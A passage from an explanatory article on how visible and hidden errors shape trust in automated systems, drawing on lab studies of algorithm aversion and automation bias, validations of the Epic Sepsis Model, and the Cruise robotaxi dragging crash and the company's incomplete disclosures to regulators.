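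For a weapons detector, the calculation also depends on what people count as a success. At the invented school in the first section, the scanner classified 99% of pupils correctly. If guards counted every pupil who passed without an alert as a success, Yang's figures would imply that their trust should keep rising. If they counted only alerts, they would see about 2,100 failures for every success, and their trust would fall to zero. Counting only alerts is probably closer to guards' experience, because alerts are what they have to act on.

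### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

The best-known experiments on how people react to a machine's errors are about forecasting. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave participants the application details of real business students and asked them to predict how well each had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. One group first watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the true results. Another made 15 forecasts of their own, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay in the next round would depend on the model's forecasts or their own.

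The model's forecasts earned an average bonus of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own. But people who had watched the model forecast were less likely to choose it. On a scale from 1 to 5, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had watched the model. People's own errors did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves.

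Dietvorst and colleagues found the same reluctance in all four studies that compared these groups, with 2,161 participants in total. In one study, the alternative to the model was another person's forecasts. In two others, the task was to rank US states by their number of airline passengers, and people made almost twice as much error as the model. In three of the four studies, even people who had seen the model outperform the human were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform.

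These results are weaker evidence about a single obvious error than they may seem. Participants saw 10 or 15 forecasts, and in the student task the model was off by about 23 percentile points on average. Nobody can tell at a glance what percentile a student will reach. Participants thought the model was better than people at avoiding obvious mistakes. The model's ordinary performance, which was good but far from perfect, put them off.

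Some of the lost confidence was also a reasonable correction. In the larger airline study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30.4 of the 50 states exactly right. Those who had watched it forecast expected 15.2, which was still too high but much closer to the actual result of about six. Estimates of the model's average error, however, were less accurate among people with experience. People with no experience thought the model was off by 5.1 ranks on average, while those who had seen how both the model and they themselves performed thought it was off by 6.5. The true figure was about 4.4.

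People can learn that a machine is less perfect than they had hoped and still underrate it. Their choices are harder to defend than their estimates, because most people who had equal confidence in the model and the human bet on the human, especially if they had watched the model. A school board that has heard a scanner described as nearly perfect could make both mistakes in turn.

The same team restated in a 2018 follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, that people are especially averse to algorithms after seeing one err. They found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, got the same result with 280 people who forecast bicycle rentals. Showing participants how the model worked had no significant effect.

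Bohlen and colleagues told participants that the model was off by about 80 bicycles on average, so they did not retest the effect of watching it make errors. Sixty-eight participants made better forecasts than the model, and 67 of them had access to its predictions. At least some people who overrule a machine are therefore correcting it, so not every departure from a model's advice should be called aversion.

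### From one system to another

The experiments so far measured trust in the same machine that made the error. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, tested whether people also expect other machines to fail. In one study, 205 people read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care had fallen from 56 to 32 hours a week. Half read a version that blamed a state algorithm, and the rest read one that blamed a state employee. All of them then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm or a person in Kentucky was to miscalculate such benefits.

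| Participants | Rating after an algorithm's failure | Rating after a person's failure |
|---|---|---|
| 205 people recruited online | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| 300 people representative of the US population | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| 202 people with a background in technology | 5.30 | 4.78 |

The second and third groups read about failures in social security payments and fraud detection, and the results were much the same. The full paper covers 13 studies with 3,724 participants.

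Longoni and colleagues think this happens because people see algorithms as more alike than humans are. In another study, 502 participants rated the similarity of algorithms that do such work at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 4.46 for people in the same jobs. This difference statistically accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in expected failures. How much participants knew about AI made no difference. But the gap disappeared when the researchers told people that the group of algorithms or employees was varied.

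The effect is modest, about half a point on a seven-point scale. Every participant in these studies read about a failure, so the results compare algorithms with people but don't show how much reading about one failure lowers trust. Ratings were above the middle of the scale even when a person had made the error.

Generalising can also be sensible, because when hundreds of schools buy the same scanner, a fault in one is good evidence about the others. Parents in Louisville had reason to take the Utica stabbing seriously because their schools were adopting the same product. A fault in a metal-sensing scanner is much weaker evidence about a camera system. Buyers seem to have avoided generalising that far, or at least it did not stop them from spending. Hempfield and Nashville both had trouble with one detector and bought others.

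People may also forgive a machine they think will improve. Longoni and colleagues cite research by Berger and others in which bad advice reduced reliance on an algorithm more than reliance on a person, unless the algorithm could learn. This could help a company that is still testing its product, as CurvePoint was at Hempfield.

### People who keep relying on a faulty aid

Errors don't always destroy trust. People sometimes show *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. At the end of an experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, the aid gave every participant a wrong diagnosis. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail accepted it (about 20%), compared with two of the 44 who had seen an early failure (4.5%).

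One failure made the students safer users. They kept using the aid but checked it more thoroughly, opening 97.4% of the information they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% in the group without an early failure. They kept checking after their trust had recovered, so a trust questionnaire at that point would not have detected the failure's continuing effect on their behavior.

Checking the information did not always help. Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, five had opened all the information that contradicted it, and four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen. The researchers compare this to looking without seeing. Something similar could happen to a reviewer who opens image after image with a box already drawn around the suspected gun.

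Training may reduce automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They could then change their answer after advice from an AI or a human analyst. On the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. After adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, the estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

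The cadets' military training may explain why their results differed from the public's, but the cadets took the test in 2025 and the public took it in 2022. Three more years of experience with AI could account for some of the difference.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups often rejected correct advice, the cadets in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. They call this algorithm aversion, but the measure seems to include people who were right from the start. Each cadet did five of the easier trials, and about 44% of trials came with AI advice, for a total of about 520 trials with advice. The analysis covers 516, so it can't have left out many trials in which the cadet and the AI agreed. A cadet who kept a correct answer would then count as having rejected good advice. In practice rounds the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, so the overcounting would be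 worse for the cadets, and there could be a real difference between the groups despite the similar percentages.

Participants got feedback only in the practice rounds, before any AI advice, so neither figure measures a reaction to a visible error. The experiment shows that people can follow bad advice from a system whose errors they have never seen, and it suggests that training or experience might make this less common.

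Trust can also survive errors that harm people's work. Müller cites research on airport baggage screening by Huegli and colleagues (2025), who found that an object detector's mistakes reduced people's performance but not their trust in it. This finding complicates the idea that one error is enough to lose users' trust, and is a reason not to treat continued trust as a sign that a system is working well.

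### From the laboratory to the school entrance

The main strength of these experiments is control. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson could change which trials the aid failed on and measure how trust changed, which no school district can do. Such comparisons are good evidence that obvious errors can reduce trust and that failures usually affect trust more than successes do, but they don't reliably predict how much trust a guard, nurse or principal will lose.

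One reason is that participants had little at stake. Yang's participants earned a bonus of $1 to $5, and those in Dietvorst's student-forecasting studies could earn at most $10 for accuracy. None of them had to face angry parents or a pupil with a knife. Higher stakes could make a guard resent errors more, as Müller's results on danger suggest. They could also make the guard more afraid to ignore the next alert, so trust might fall a long way while reliance hardly changed.

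The aids in these experiments were also far more reliable than a school detector's alerts. Yang and colleagues chose reliabilities of 70% or more because earlier research had found that less reliable aids can make people perform worse. In Baltimore County, fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district required a call to the police. The experiments tested how people respond to occasional errors, so they may be a poor guide to how people respond to a detector that succeeds only occasionally.

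Participants usually found out at once whether the aid was right. A guard has to search the bag to find out, and a nurse may wait hours to learn whether an alarm was justified, while looking after other patients. The students in the spacecraft simulation also had side tasks, which makes their situation somewhat closer to a nurse's, but they could check the aid with a few clicks. A guard who has to spend 30 seconds on every search may not stay as careful as they did.

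Most participants could also choose whether to use the aid, which guards often can't do. Dietvorst's results are perhaps more relevant to the official who chooses between a machine and an alternative. But that choice also involves contracts, lawsuits and public fear of shootings, which the experiments didn't include.

The difference in time scale from the experiments is largest for a school principal. The students in the spacecraft experiment saw 20 correct diagnoses in two hours. An average school in Baltimore County gets about six alerts a year, so 20 alerts would take more than three years, and probably none of them would be for a real gun.

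## A hospital sepsis alarm whose errors were hard to see

Unlike the participants in these experiments, hospital staff who receive a sepsis alarm may never find out whether it was right. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and about one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, have many other causes.

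In 2018 Epic Systems released the Epic Sepsis Model, software that searches electronic health records for patients who are developing sepsis. More than half of US hospitals use Epic's records system, and hundreds adopted the model before anyone had published an independent validation of it. In June 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published one, which showed that the model had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases at their hospital.

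### How the model scores a patient

The first version is a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts about a patient and turns the total into a probability:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Each x is an input from the patient's record, such as age, a laboratory result or a drug order. Each b is the weight Epic derived for that input from the records of past patients at three health systems. The inputs include antibiotic orders, which later became a main point of criticism.

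The model recalculates the risk every 15 or 20 minutes as a score from 0 to 100. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, describes the score as the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours. Each hospital chooses its own alert threshold. Epic suggested one between 5 and 8, and Michigan chose 6. Two emergency departments in Houston also use 6, and a warning there interrupts any doctor or nurse who opens the chart of a patient whose score is above it, according to Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*.

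If the score were an accurate probability, 6% would be the right threshold, under the rule from the clarinet case, for a hospital that considers a missed case about 16 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio seems reasonable, since a missed case can kill a patient and a false alarm may require only a few minutes and a blood test.

### The Michigan validation

The researchers took the scores from 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019 and checked which patients had developed sepsis. At a threshold of 6, their published totals give:

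| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model detected 33% of sepsis cases. It flagged 18% of all hospital stays, and 12% of those flagged involved sepsis. It flagged about 22 new patients a day, 19 of whom did not have sepsis.

Epic had described the model's performance with a different measure, the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported that Epic's figures ranged from 0.76 to 0.83, but Michigan's result was 0.63. The model classified about 80% of stays correctly, not 63%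 as Tech Brew (2021) took the AUC to mean, though a model that never raised an alert would have been right for 93%.

The researchers also found that the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had been slow to give antibiotics. These patients made up 7% of the sepsis cases. The researchers considered this a poor result, but an Epic spokesperson told TechTarget that these were patients "who otherwise might have been missed".

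Epic had a point. The 183 patients were about four a week, and staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find each one. At five minutes a check, that is a little over three hours of work for each patient found, which could be well worth it for a disease in which every hour's delay matters. But this assumes that staff would check the 38th patient as carefully as the first, and that the alert would come early enough to help.

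### Why Epic's figures were higher

Part of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. No single test can show whether a patient has it. Epic counted patients as having sepsis if their hospitals billed for it, and dated its onset to when a doctor intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Michigan used clinical criteria closer to those of the US health authorities. Singh says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its model in effect predicted when doctors would recognise sepsis, and that doctors sometimes miss it.

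A model can do well on that test by picking up signs that a doctor is already worried. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested for this with 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 4.9% of them with sepsis. They calculated the model's performance three times, each time cutting off its scores at an earlier point:

| Scores counted up to … | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
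|---|---|---|---|
| discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| the moment the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of suspicion were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up when organs lack oxygen. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. In the last row, the positive predictive value is about the same as the base rate, so picking patients at random would have worked about as well. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) likened this performance to a coin toss.

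Copying the doctors explains only part of the drop, because the model also has less information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders, and its AUC also fell, by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUC of Epic's model fell by 0.15, so the missing clues from doctors may account for a little over a third of its drop.

The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several conditions. A hospital full of very ill people is a difficult new setting for a sepsis alarm because many patients without sepsis look like patients who have it, much as laptops in a school can resemble weapons on a metal scanner.

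Epic objected that the Michigan researchers had chosen a threshold that "casts a wide net" and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. The first objection is weak because the threshold was within Epic's suggested range and the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed even more cases than the two-thirds it already did. The second objection is more serious, but it also means that Epic's own figures were a poor guide to how the model would perform without tuning.

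### The revised model

Epic released a second version in November 2022. It replaced the single formula with a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before it. Epic also adopted a newer clinical definition, Sepsis-3, and began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients before using it, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. A spokesperson, quoted in the AI Incident Database, said that Sepsis-3 "didn't exist when we developed our first sepsis model". Sepsis-3 dates from 2016, two years before the first version's release, so Epic must have developed that model before the definition appeared or chosen not to redo it afterward.

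Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version in four health systems that had each trained it on local data. It beat the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and the new version's from 0.82 to 0.92. It also held up when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors suspected sepsis, with an AUC between 0.80 and 0.90. To compare the sites, they set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it could score:

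| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases with no usable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The hospitals still differed after local training. If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases, and ward staff would have no easy way to notice. The bottom row shows a further limit. The model is unreliable in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues left out anyone who developed sepsis before the model had produced a usable score. At Michigan, catching 60% of the remaining 70% means catching about 42% of all sepsis cases.

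In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a locally trained copy at Mass General Brigham in Boston without showing its scores to staff. Among 198,494 hospital visits, they found 5,832 cases of sepsis by the Sepsis-3 definition but only 2,366 by the definition US hospitals use for quality reports. The AUC was 0.89 for the first definition and 0.94 for the second. It barely changed when they counted only scores from before doctors ordered antibiotics or blood cultures. But for Sepsis-3 it fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test, which Kamran and colleagues had found was often the earliest sign that doctors suspected sepsis. The new version therefore seems to give doctors some information they don't already have, though less than its overall AUC suggests.

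False alarms remain common. At the threshold that best balanced false alarms against missed cases, the model flagged 21% of visits in Boston, and 11% of those patients had sepsis. That share, the model's positive predictive value, did not exceed 50% at any threshold. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a value of about 60% would be a reasonable balance between helping doctors and wearing them out.

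Even these figures understate what a nurse would see, because they count each hospital stay once, however many times the score crosses the threshold. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of figure for a version without local training at three other Boston-area hospitals. Counting by individual prediction instead of by stay raised the number of false alerts for every true one from six to 24 and lowered the AUC from 0.86 to 0.62.

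Hospitals often mute repeated alerts for several hours to spare the staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53. They think an early false alarm often silenced the model just before the patient developed sepsis, so it missed the real case.

### Nurses, doctors and hospitals

The clearest account of how staff reacted comes from Michigan in the first wave of COVID-19, more than a year before the critical study. Piatek reports in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that daily alerts across four health systems rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, which works out to about 2.2 times as many alerts per patient. Nurses at Michigan told the hospital that the volume felt untenable, and the hospital paused the alerts.

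Some of the extra alerts were probably justified, because COVID patients were sicker than the surgical patients they replaced. The nurses objected to the workload, which they could judge without knowing the model's accuracy. Doctors and nurses call it *alert fatigue* when people respond less and less as alerts pile up. It resembles the cry-wolf effect, but correct alerts can cause it too. In Houston, half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun. A doctor who has already started treatment learns nothing from a pop-up about sepsis but still has to close it.

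STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reported in May 2026 that the first version sent so many alerts that "doctors tuned them out or hospitals turned them off". This is hard to quantify. The study of the COVID surge did not measure alert fatigue, and the validations described here compared scores with diagnoses but did not record how often anyone acted on an alert or whether staff trusted it. Closed alerts are also ambiguous evidence, because a nurse who closes a pop-up may have ignored it or may have just examined the patient.

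Hospitals' decisions are easier to trace, and many kept the model. The Houston hospitals switched on the first version in December 2022, a year and a half after the Michigan study and a month after Epic released the second version. Ostermayer and colleagues found that only 7.6% of flagged patients developed sepsis within six hours of an alert. Michigan went back to the first version after the pause. Wong and colleagues report that all four of their sites used it for live alerts until they introduced the second. Michigan did so in November 2024, more than three years after its own researchers published their criticism. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version, compared with 95 on the second.

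Some studies suggested that the alarm helped. Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, describes a randomised trial at MetroHealth in which patients got antibiotics sooner and did better when staff, including pharmacists, received the alerts. An alert that only repeats a doctor's suspicion could still save time if it gets a pharmacist to prepare the drug. Another hospital recorded 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after introducing the alerts, but Dutta and colleagues warn that the hospital identified cases from billing codes and may have begun to diagnose milder ones. A third study, which Kamran and colleagues cite, found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

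### Did low visibility protect trust?

A guard who opens a bag and finds a binder knows within seconds that the scanner was wrong. A false sepsis alert looks like sensible caution when the patient is a feverish 70-year-old who turns out to have a urinary infection. Misses are even harder to spot, because a doctor eventually diagnoses the patient and has no particular reason to check whether the software raised an alert. People also find sepsis difficult to recognise, so if Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson's results carry over to hospitals, even an error that staff do notice should reduce their trust in the model less than an error on a task people find easy.

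Late alerts may even have raised trust. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, people trusted the aid more when it agreed with an answer they had already got right. A doctor who orders antibiotics and then sees a sepsis warning could take the warning as a sign that the model works, even though the order had helped push the score over the threshold.

The model's errors were hard to see, which probably protected it from its buyers' doubts, at least until 2021. Hospitals had only Epic's figures, and staff could not have learned from their daily work on the wards that the model's AUC was 0.63. Patients were even less likely to find out. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* notes that nobody is required to report centrally when faulty AI leads to poor care.

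The difficulty of seeing the model's errors explains less well why many hospitals kept it after 2021, when any hospital could read the results. Guidelines strongly recommend screening patients for sepsis, the authorities judge hospitals on their sepsis rates, and Epic's model was already inside the records system. Wong and colleagues could not run both versions silently side by side because their hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care, which shows that the hospitals relied on the model but not necessarily that they trusted it.

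The nurses couldn't easily tell which of the sepsis model's alerts were wrong, but they still distrusted it because they could see how many alerts it sent.

A hospital can count its system's misses more easily than a school can. Sepsis affects a few patients in every hundred, and their records eventually show who had it, so a hospital can run the model for a few months without showing anyone its alerts, then count both misses and false alarms. Mass General Brigham tested the second version this way before deciding whether to show its alerts. A school could count a gun detector's false alarms in the same way, but it might take years for someone to bring in a gun that the detector could miss.

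## A robotaxi collision and the report that left part of it out

Hospital staff rarely saw the sepsis model's errors because sepsis made them hard to recognise. In October 2023, a robotaxi in San Francisco made an error that anyone could understand, but California's regulators learned of it late because the car's operator had not pointed it out.

Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors (GM) bought in 2016, began offering driverless rides in San Francisco in 2021. On the evening of 2 October 2023, one of its cars ran over a woman whom another car had just hit. The Cruise car stopped, then moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and in December 2024 GM stopped funding the service. The car's error was only part of what went wrong, so this is not a clear case of one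 failure destroying trust in a system.

### Nine seconds on Fifth Street

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated what Cruise had told officials, and the engineering consultancy Exponent investigated what the car had done. Cruise (2024) filed both firms' reports with a state regulator. The robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light and set off when it turned green. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against her signal. She passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

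| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The software's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan point to a possible collision |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi, travelling at 19.1 mph, starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| +1.78 | It stops with her underneath |
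| +1.83 | It moves off again, reaching 7.7 mph |
| +8.8 | It stops for good |

A human driver would probably have hit her too. Exponent estimated that drivers need at least 1.1 seconds to react even to a hazard they expect, and then about as long to brake. The robotaxi would have had to start braking by the moment she landed in its lane to avoid her completely.

The engineer Philip Koopman points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that the robotaxi had an earlier warning. Its camera captured the Nissan hitting the woman, which left about two seconds to start braking. But the software checked only whether the woman or the Nissan would enter the robotaxi's path, not whether they would hit each other. Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might have hit her even if it had reacted to the first collision, but that is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation of the last moment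 to brake.

It is therefore debatable whether the robotaxi should have avoided the impact, but its second movement was an obvious error. Exponent wrote that an attentive driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without finding out what it was.

### Why the car moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software chose between an emergency stop and the milder response of pulling over out of traffic. The choice depended partly on which side of the car had been hit, which the software worked out from the last tracked position of the object the car had hit.

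The woman was lying too close to the car for its laser sensors to detect most of her. Just before the impact they picked up only a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact and directed the car to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it could have stayed, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so it drove on to find a place to stop.

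To respond correctly, the software had to locate her but did not have to identify her as a person, because after a collision it treated everything except vehicles as a possible pedestrian. One side camera had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and did not track them. The manoeuvre could have continued for up to 100 feet. It ended sooner because her body held the car back and made a wheel spin, and the mismatch in wheel speeds triggered a fault mode that stopped the car.

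Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Apart from the map error, the car did what its designers had specified. Pulling over makes sense after a minor side collision, because a stationary car blocks traffic and may cause another crash. Cruise had already drawn a lot of criticism for its stranded cars, which Koopman thinks may have encouraged this design. The designers had not prepared for a person who came off another car's bonnet, landed low in front of the robotaxi and ended up underneath it.

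The new setting here was a rare combination of events on the same streets where the system had been validated. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, called it an "edge case", and staff described the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact as an "insane hypothetical". The company had driven more than five million miles before a pedestrian was injured. But a situation that arises once in ten million miles on average has about a 61% chance of never appearing in five million, so that record offers limited reassurance, and more test driving is a slow way to find such cases.

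A cautious general rule could have helped even if nobody had predicted this crash. Remote assistants in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but the car had paused for only a twentieth of a second before moving again. According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), the dragging would not have happened if the car had waited for a remote assistant to confirm that it could move.

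### What Cruise told whom

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise engineer posted in the company's emergency chat channel that the car had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees attended a meeting about the crash at 6 a.m., and senior leaders discussed the dragging at 6:45. Quinn Emanuel pieced together what Cruise then told people outside the company:

| Audience | First contact about the crash | Full video |
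|---|---|---|
| Journalists | A video that ended around the impact, and a statement that the car had stopped at once | Never shown |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency | A video call on 3 October in which the picture kept cutting out | Sent the same afternoon |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | A meeting on 3 October; the two sides dispute which video Cruise played | Sent on 13 October |
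| California Public Utilities Commission | A phone call on 3 October that left out the dragging | Sent on 19 October |
| San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials | A meeting on 3 October with the full video and no technical trouble | Played up to six times |

In the first four cases, nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging at that first contact. Staff planned to let the video "speak for itself" and answer any questions. The city officials, who could see the video properly, asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise confirmed that it was.

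Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess in Hopes of Returning to* (2024) cites two people familiar with the video who said the dragging was easy to miss. But the city officials noticed the second movement, and a Cruise employee who first saw the video at that meeting described it as a "jolt of lightning". The movement seems to have been obvious to anyone with a clear picture, though it was less obvious that the car was dragging a person. Poor internet connections made it more important for Cruise to describe what had happened.

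The treatment of journalists is harder to excuse. The communications team did not yet know about the dragging when it wrote the statement that the car had stopped immediately. Cruise's leaders then learned about the dragging, discussed a correction and decided against one, partly because they feared more bad news. Staff kept giving reporters the false statement that afternoon. The leaders were preoccupied with early news stories that blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan. Their complaint was fair, but their own statement left out the dragging. The dragging became public on 6 October, when Forbes quoted a local politician.

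Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA, although such reports must include details of what happened after a crash. The paralegal who drafted the first one said he had not known about the dragging. But Koopman points out that Cruise's deputy general counsel approved the draft, and notes from that morning record her calling the car's second movement the "biggest issue". Cruise added the dragging in early November, after GM urged it to.

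Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone at Cruise had set out to mislead regulators. Its best argument is that Cruise sent the full video to NHTSA and showed it to the city on the same day, which it would have been unlikely to do if it was trying to hide the video from the DMV. However, two interviewees recalled hearing that a colleague felt relieved after the DMV meeting because DMV officials had not brought up the dragging. The firm, whose clients were Cruise and GM, interviewed 88 Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators. Smith (2024) adds that the firm's report contains nothing on GM's internal discussions.

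Federal prosecutors later took a harsher view. In November 2024 Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The admission is strong evidence that the written omissions were not just careless, though it does not prove what Cruise's staff intended at the meetings.

### The error, the omission and the money

California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gave two reasons for stopping Cruise's driverless service on 24 October: the car's behaviour showed that Cruise's vehicles might not respond safely after hitting a pedestrian, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information by not disclosing the car's second movement. The company could still test cars with a safety driver on board, according to California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). Cruise then paused its driverless cars everywhere and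 recalled all 950 of them for a software update that would have kept the car still on 2 October.

The first reason suggests that the error alone could have led to a suspension. The DMV might even have acted sooner if Cruise had described the dragging on 3 October. NHTSA had the full video that day and opened an investigation two weeks later without ordering the cars off the road. But the two agencies have different powers, so NHTSA's response is weak evidence of what California would have done.

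There is stronger evidence that the omission made matters much worse. The DMV had arranged to meet Cruise on 3 October to discuss expanding the company's fleet. On 13 October, officials received a different video from the one they wanted, and Cruise staff found them "very mistrustful". Three days later, one official said that Cruise had misled them. The day before the suspension, a contact in the governor's office told Cruise's consultant that the DMV was angry because it did not believe it had seen the full video.

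Koopman argues that the failure to disclose, more than the crash, was the main reason operations had to shut down. SiliconANGLE (2024) likewise thought that one accident should not have been enough to cause the shutdown. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a self-inflicted wound, but the firm had been hired to examine the disclosures and not the safety of the cars, so it was likely to find the cause in the disclosures.

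An omission can damage trust in a way that a driving error can't, because it casts doubt on every report the company has ever filed. Suppose the software responds dangerously in one serious crash in ten. If the company always reports this, a regulator who reads a report that mentions no dangerous response can be sure the software behaved well. If the company leaves it out half the time, then out of 100 reports, five mention a dangerous response, 90 correctly mention none, and five leave one out. Five of the 95 reports that mention none are therefore falsely reassuring, and the regulator can't tell which.

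NHTSA had reason to look beyond this crash, because a software update can fix a car that moves when it should stay still but can't complete old reports. In a September 2024 settlement, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million for incomplete reporting, according to Fortune (2024). NHTSA recorded in the agreement that Cruise had reviewed its earlier crash reports and amended four of them. Cruise also had to submit regular reports and meet the agency every quarter, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Penalized Over Incomplete Reports on Robotaxi Crash*.

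Trust in robotaxis was already strained before October. They had obstructed emergency crews, and in August 2023 a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV then asked Cruise to scale back its operations. The city had already asked the state to impose safety requirements before allowing robotaxis to expand, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023).

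These complaints probably made officials less patient with Cruise, but they don't explain the timing of the suspension, since the DMV was still willing to discuss a larger fleet the day after the crash. General hostility to robotaxis doesn't explain it either. KQED reported that Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had received the same state authorisation as Cruise that August, and the suspension did not apply to Waymo.

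Cruise also survived the suspension. Vogt resigned and the company cut about a quarter of its workforce, but by autumn 2024 it was restarting tests in Phoenix, Houston and Dallas, according to CleanTechnica's *Cruise And Its Parent Company, General Motors, Must Pay $1.5 Million Penalty*. GM withdrew that December, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year.

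The crash and the omission together explain the suspension. The closure was a business decision that GM made fourteen months after the crash. The suspension and the closure are connected, because Cruise kept spending money during the pause while Waymo kept carrying passengers. But a richer or more patient owner might have continued, and GM might have given up on such an expensive service even without the crash.

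There is little sign that the public lost as much trust. In annual surveys by AAA, the US motoring organisation, 68% of drivers said in early 2023 that they were afraid of riding in a fully self-driving car, and 66% said so in early 2024. The big increase, from 55% to 68%, had come the year before the crash. National figures may not reflect a change in San Francisco, but they suggest that Cruise's main problem was with its regulators.

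### Waymo and the school buses

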